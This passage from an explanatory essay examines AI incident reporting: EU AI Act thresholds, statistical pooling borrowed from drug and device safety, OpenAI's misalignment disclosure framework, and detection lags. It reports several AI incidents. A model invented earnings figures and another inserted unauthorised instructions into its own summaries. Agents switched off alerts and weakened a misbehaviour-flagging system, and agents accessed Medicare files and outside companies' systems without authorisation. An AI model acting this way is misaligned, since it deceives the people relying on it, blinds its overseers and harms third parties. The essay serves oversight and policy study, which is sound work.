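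Even a complete list of failures would not give a failure rate, which also depends on how much people used the systems. The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, incidents per use fell by 22%, but if they used it 20% more, incidents per use rose by 29%. News coverage also biases the count, because a journalist will write about one deleted database but not about 10,000 slightly wrong refunds.

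Entries in incident databases also rarely explain why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) attributes this partly to voluntary reporting, because databases that rely on it usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. The databases are most useful for showing that a kind of failure can happen, which requires only one well-documented case.

### What EU law treats as serious

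The European Union's AI Act makes some reports compulsory. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a death or serious damage to someone's health
- a serious disruption to the running of critical infrastructure that cannot be undone
- a breach of EU rules meant to protect fundamental rights
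- serious harm to property or the environment.

Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act apply to providers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

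These duties have little practical effect yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own safety laws. But developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office under Article 55, as Hennis points out.

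Most small harms fall below the threshold when an authority considers them individually. If an agent underpays 100,000 customers by $2 each, no customer suffers serious harm to property. But the definition also covers a "malfunctioning", and a provider could treat the whole fault as one malfunctioning that caused a $200,000 loss. That reading suits a fixed rule like Robodebt's, where one method produced all the false debts. It suits a language model much less well, because its scattered errors may have no single identifiable cause.

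Small harms are most likely to count as reportable incidents when they breach fundamental rights, because that part of the definition does not include the word "serious". Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 12% of qualified women. Among 50,000 qualified women, the tool rejects 1,000 more than it would at the men's rate. Each rejection looks ordinary, but the difference in rates may breach EU law on equal treatment. The provider can detect that difference only by pooling data from thousands of cases, so it has to do this before it can know that it has something to report.

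Read literally, the same words could cover trivial errors. EU data-protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and data protection is itself a fundamental right, so a single wrong birthday in an applicant's file might count. Authorities are unlikely to want a report about each such error. A workable threshold would be to report errors that recur or that affect some groups more than others, even if each case is small.

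Even when errors fall below the reporting threshold, a provider must correct a high-risk system that no longer meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy. The provider must alert the authorities only if the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so a rising rate of small errors could stay in the provider's files.

The wiki episode shows that the law can also fail to cover unusual events. Hennis concludes that none of the four outcomes fits, though he acknowledges that this is his own reading, not a regulator's ruling. The EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* finds that the episode fits neither category cleanly. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that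 the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover such events either.

### How medicine pools minor events

Medical device makers in the EU have to report some harms that are individually minor. Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation covers non-serious incidents and expected side effects. The maker has to report a statistically significant rise in their frequency or severity if the rise could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk and lead to unacceptable risks. The maker has to specify the expected frequency, the statistical method and the observation period in advance.

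For example, the maker of a blood-sugar monitor might expect 20 false alarms per 100,000 days of use. In a quarter with 200,000 days of use, it expects 40 false alarms but receives reports of 58. If false alarms are independent, there is less than a 1% chance of seeing 58 or more at the expected rate, so the increase is significant. If patients had used the monitors for 290,000 days, 58 would be the expected number. The maker could do the same calculation continuously with the control charts described earlier.

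AI software that qualifies as a medical device falls under Article 88. The AI Act has no equivalent for hiring tools or benefits systems, although the data that Article 72 requires would often be enough to calculate a trend.

Drug regulators face a harder problem because they receive reports from doctors and patients without knowing how many people took each drug. They look for drugs where one kind of complaint makes up an unusually large share of the reports, such as liver problems for a hypothetical drug X.

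| | Liver problems | Other problems | All reports | Share about the liver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 180 | 200 | 10% |
| All other drugs | 250 | 9,750 | 10,000 | 2.5% |

The proportional reporting ratio divides the first share by the second:

PRR = (20/200) / (250/10,000) = 4

If drug X's reports resembled those for other drugs, only five would be about the liver. A common rule of thumb identifies a signal when there are at least three reports of the problem, the ratio of actual to expected reports is at least 2, and the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from chance, is at least 4. For drug X, the chi-squared statistic is about 40. A signal is a reason to investigate but does not prove that the drug caused the harm, since doctors may give drug X mainly to people who already have liver disease.

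The ratio doesn't require exposure figures, but it is affected by reports of other problems. If a news story about headaches prompts 600 extra reports on drug X, liver problems fall to 20 out of 800 reports, or 2.5%. The ratio falls to 1 and the signal disappears, although just as many people have liver problems. A drug that caused every kind of harm ten times as often as its rivals would also have a ratio of 1 for each harm.

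AI incident reports would need common categories before they could be pooled. If half of doctors file a physical examination that an AI system invented under "hallucination" and the other half file it under "record error", each category receives only half the reports of that error. Drug-safety staff avoid this by coding reports with a shared medical dictionary.

Reports would also need version numbers, because pooling versions can hide a fault in one of them. Suppose there are 1,000 reports about an AI scribe, and 60 of them concern notes of examinations that never took place. That is 6% of its reports, compared with 3% for other scribes, a ratio of 2. But if 50 of the 60 come from one version with 200 reports, that version's share is 25%, and its ratio is more than 8. The remaining versions have 10 such reports out of 800, or 1.25%, which is lower than the share for other scribes. The maker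 can then withdraw the faulty version and leave the others in use.

Exposure figures, such as the number of notes or decisions each version produces, would let regulators calculate incident rates and trends. Developers have these figures but may regard them as commercial secrets. Developers could share them with a regulator in confidence or publish them in broad bands.

Companies can already pool weak evidence from their own users. In January 2026, OpenAI described using AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that a user's mood worsened. The models then look for misbehaviour by ChatGPT that could explain the change and group similar cases. Conversations in which the mood had worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain misbehaviour. This method can reveal a problem that no single user would report, but it will miss errors that leave users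 content, such as flattery or an overly generous refund.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published rules for disclosing misalignment, its term for model behaviour that departs from intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The rules cover development, testing and public use. According to The Standard (2026), an event can qualify even if it harmed nobody and is not part of a pattern. This threshold is much lower than the AI Act's, and the wiki episode would probably have met it.

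OpenAI used to disclose cases of misaligned model behaviour irregularly. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes OpenAI as saying that it often waited until it could combine several cases in one report or add them to the documentation for a new model. The company now intends to publish sooner, even when it hasn't fully explained or fixed the behaviour.

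Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and safety staff then decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks: OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, but has no fixed timetable for complex ones. According to Varghese in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face would have been on the slowest track. The deadlines are therefore strictest for the cases that matter least to outsiders. This is partly justified because publishing details before a victim has repaired a weakness could invite further attacks, but that risk doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim.

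OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports. All of them concern unreleased models or training runs, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Not solved*, and none had significant consequences. In one case, a model made up earnings figures it could not find. In another, a model wrote unauthorised instructions into 27 summaries of its own work. That count is hard to interpret without the total number of summaries, and OpenAI warns that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs.

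According to the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI published one case 38 days after finding it on 9 August, another 69 days after finding it on 9 July, and at least two more 114 days after finding them on 25 May. One of the events happened in October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, about 11 months before the public heard of it.

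The company has since published at least one more report. In October it disclosed that agents had interfered with an internal system for flagging misbehaviour, and said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation", according to *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026). This is the kind of early disclosure the framework promised, but reports that depend on a company's own monitoring may be incomplete if agents can interfere with it.

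OpenAI still chooses which cases to publish. It says it will develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Until other developers adopt the same criteria, a company that publishes more cases than its rivals may be more open about its incidents rather than have more of them.

### Detection lag in two cases

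Detection lag is the time between the first error of a particular kind and its discovery. Two cases from 2026 have dates precise enough to separate this lag from the time the company then took to disclose the error.

| | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Anthropic's earliest breach |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 June | April |
| Company found it | By 12 August, at most 55 days later | 24 July, 85 to 114 days later |
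| Company notified those affected | 10 September, at least 29 days later | 27 July, 3 days later |
| Public learned of it | Late September | 30 July |

In the first case, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the company discovered the event during a review of billions of past runs. OpenAI attributed the further delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

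The government lost more time after OpenAI's email arrived. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, 93 days after it happened.

The low rating was a reasonable measure of the damage but understated the incident's importance. The incident was the first of its kind in Australia, and the government responded with a taskforce, a review of how agencies handle AI incidents and an inquiry into whether anyone had broken the law. A reporting system that ranks cases only by harm will give too little attention to a harmless first example of a new kind of failure.

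During tests of their cybersecurity skills, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In the most serious case, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model's code ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests, and the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that it also temporarily halted training and tightened its security rules.

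OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to start a search two days later. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found all three incidents within two days. Six of the runs had led to breaches, or about one in 23,500. The harm had gone unnoticed for up to three months, so most of the delay came before the search began. The two victims Anthropic was able to reach had noticed nothing. This is some of the best evidence for public reporting, because one company's disclosure led another to discover harm it had missed.

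Reporting lags also distort trends. Suppose incidents take 84 days on average to become public, as long as OpenAI took to notify Australia, and the delays follow an exponential distribution. A count at the end of a quarter would include only about 39% of that quarter's incidents, so the latest quarter would look much safer than earlier ones even if nothing had improved. The average is probably too low, because it omits incidents that nobody ever discovers.

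### Triage and the incentive not to look

Wide reporting creates work for the people who receive the reports. *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that Services Australia checked its public inbox once a day and that the inbox attracted hoaxes. If a regulator received 10,000 AI reports a month and spent 15 minutes on each, it would need about 16 full-time staff just to read them. Staff could easily miss important reports among trivial ones.

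Pooling minor incident reports reduces the work of reviewing them because nobody has to read every one. A short form with a category, a version number and the date would be enough for software to calculate ratios and trends, and staff could read the individual reports behind any unusual result. Severe harms, security breaches and new kinds of failure would still need a separate channel that someone watches at all hours.

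Providers' incentive not to look for incidents is harder to remove. The AI Act's 15-day limit starts when a provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that never searches its records may never face a deadline. OpenAI's review led to an international dispute and possible legal trouble, and Australia might never have found out if the company had not searched.

Publishing raw counts would strengthen this incentive. Suppose one company has 100 incidents and finds 80 of them, while another has 200 and finds 20. Anyone who ranks them by reported incidents will think the second company is four times as safe, although it has twice as many incidents.

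US aviation encourages people to report their own mistakes by protecting those who do. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection excludes accidents and crimes. A similar rule for minor AI errors would encourage companies to look for them, but it should not shield companies from claims by people they have harmed.

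Regulators could also require companies to search a random sample of their records and publish its size with the results, as Anthropic did with its 141,006 runs. Readers could then use the rule of three to see how little a small sample without incidents proves.
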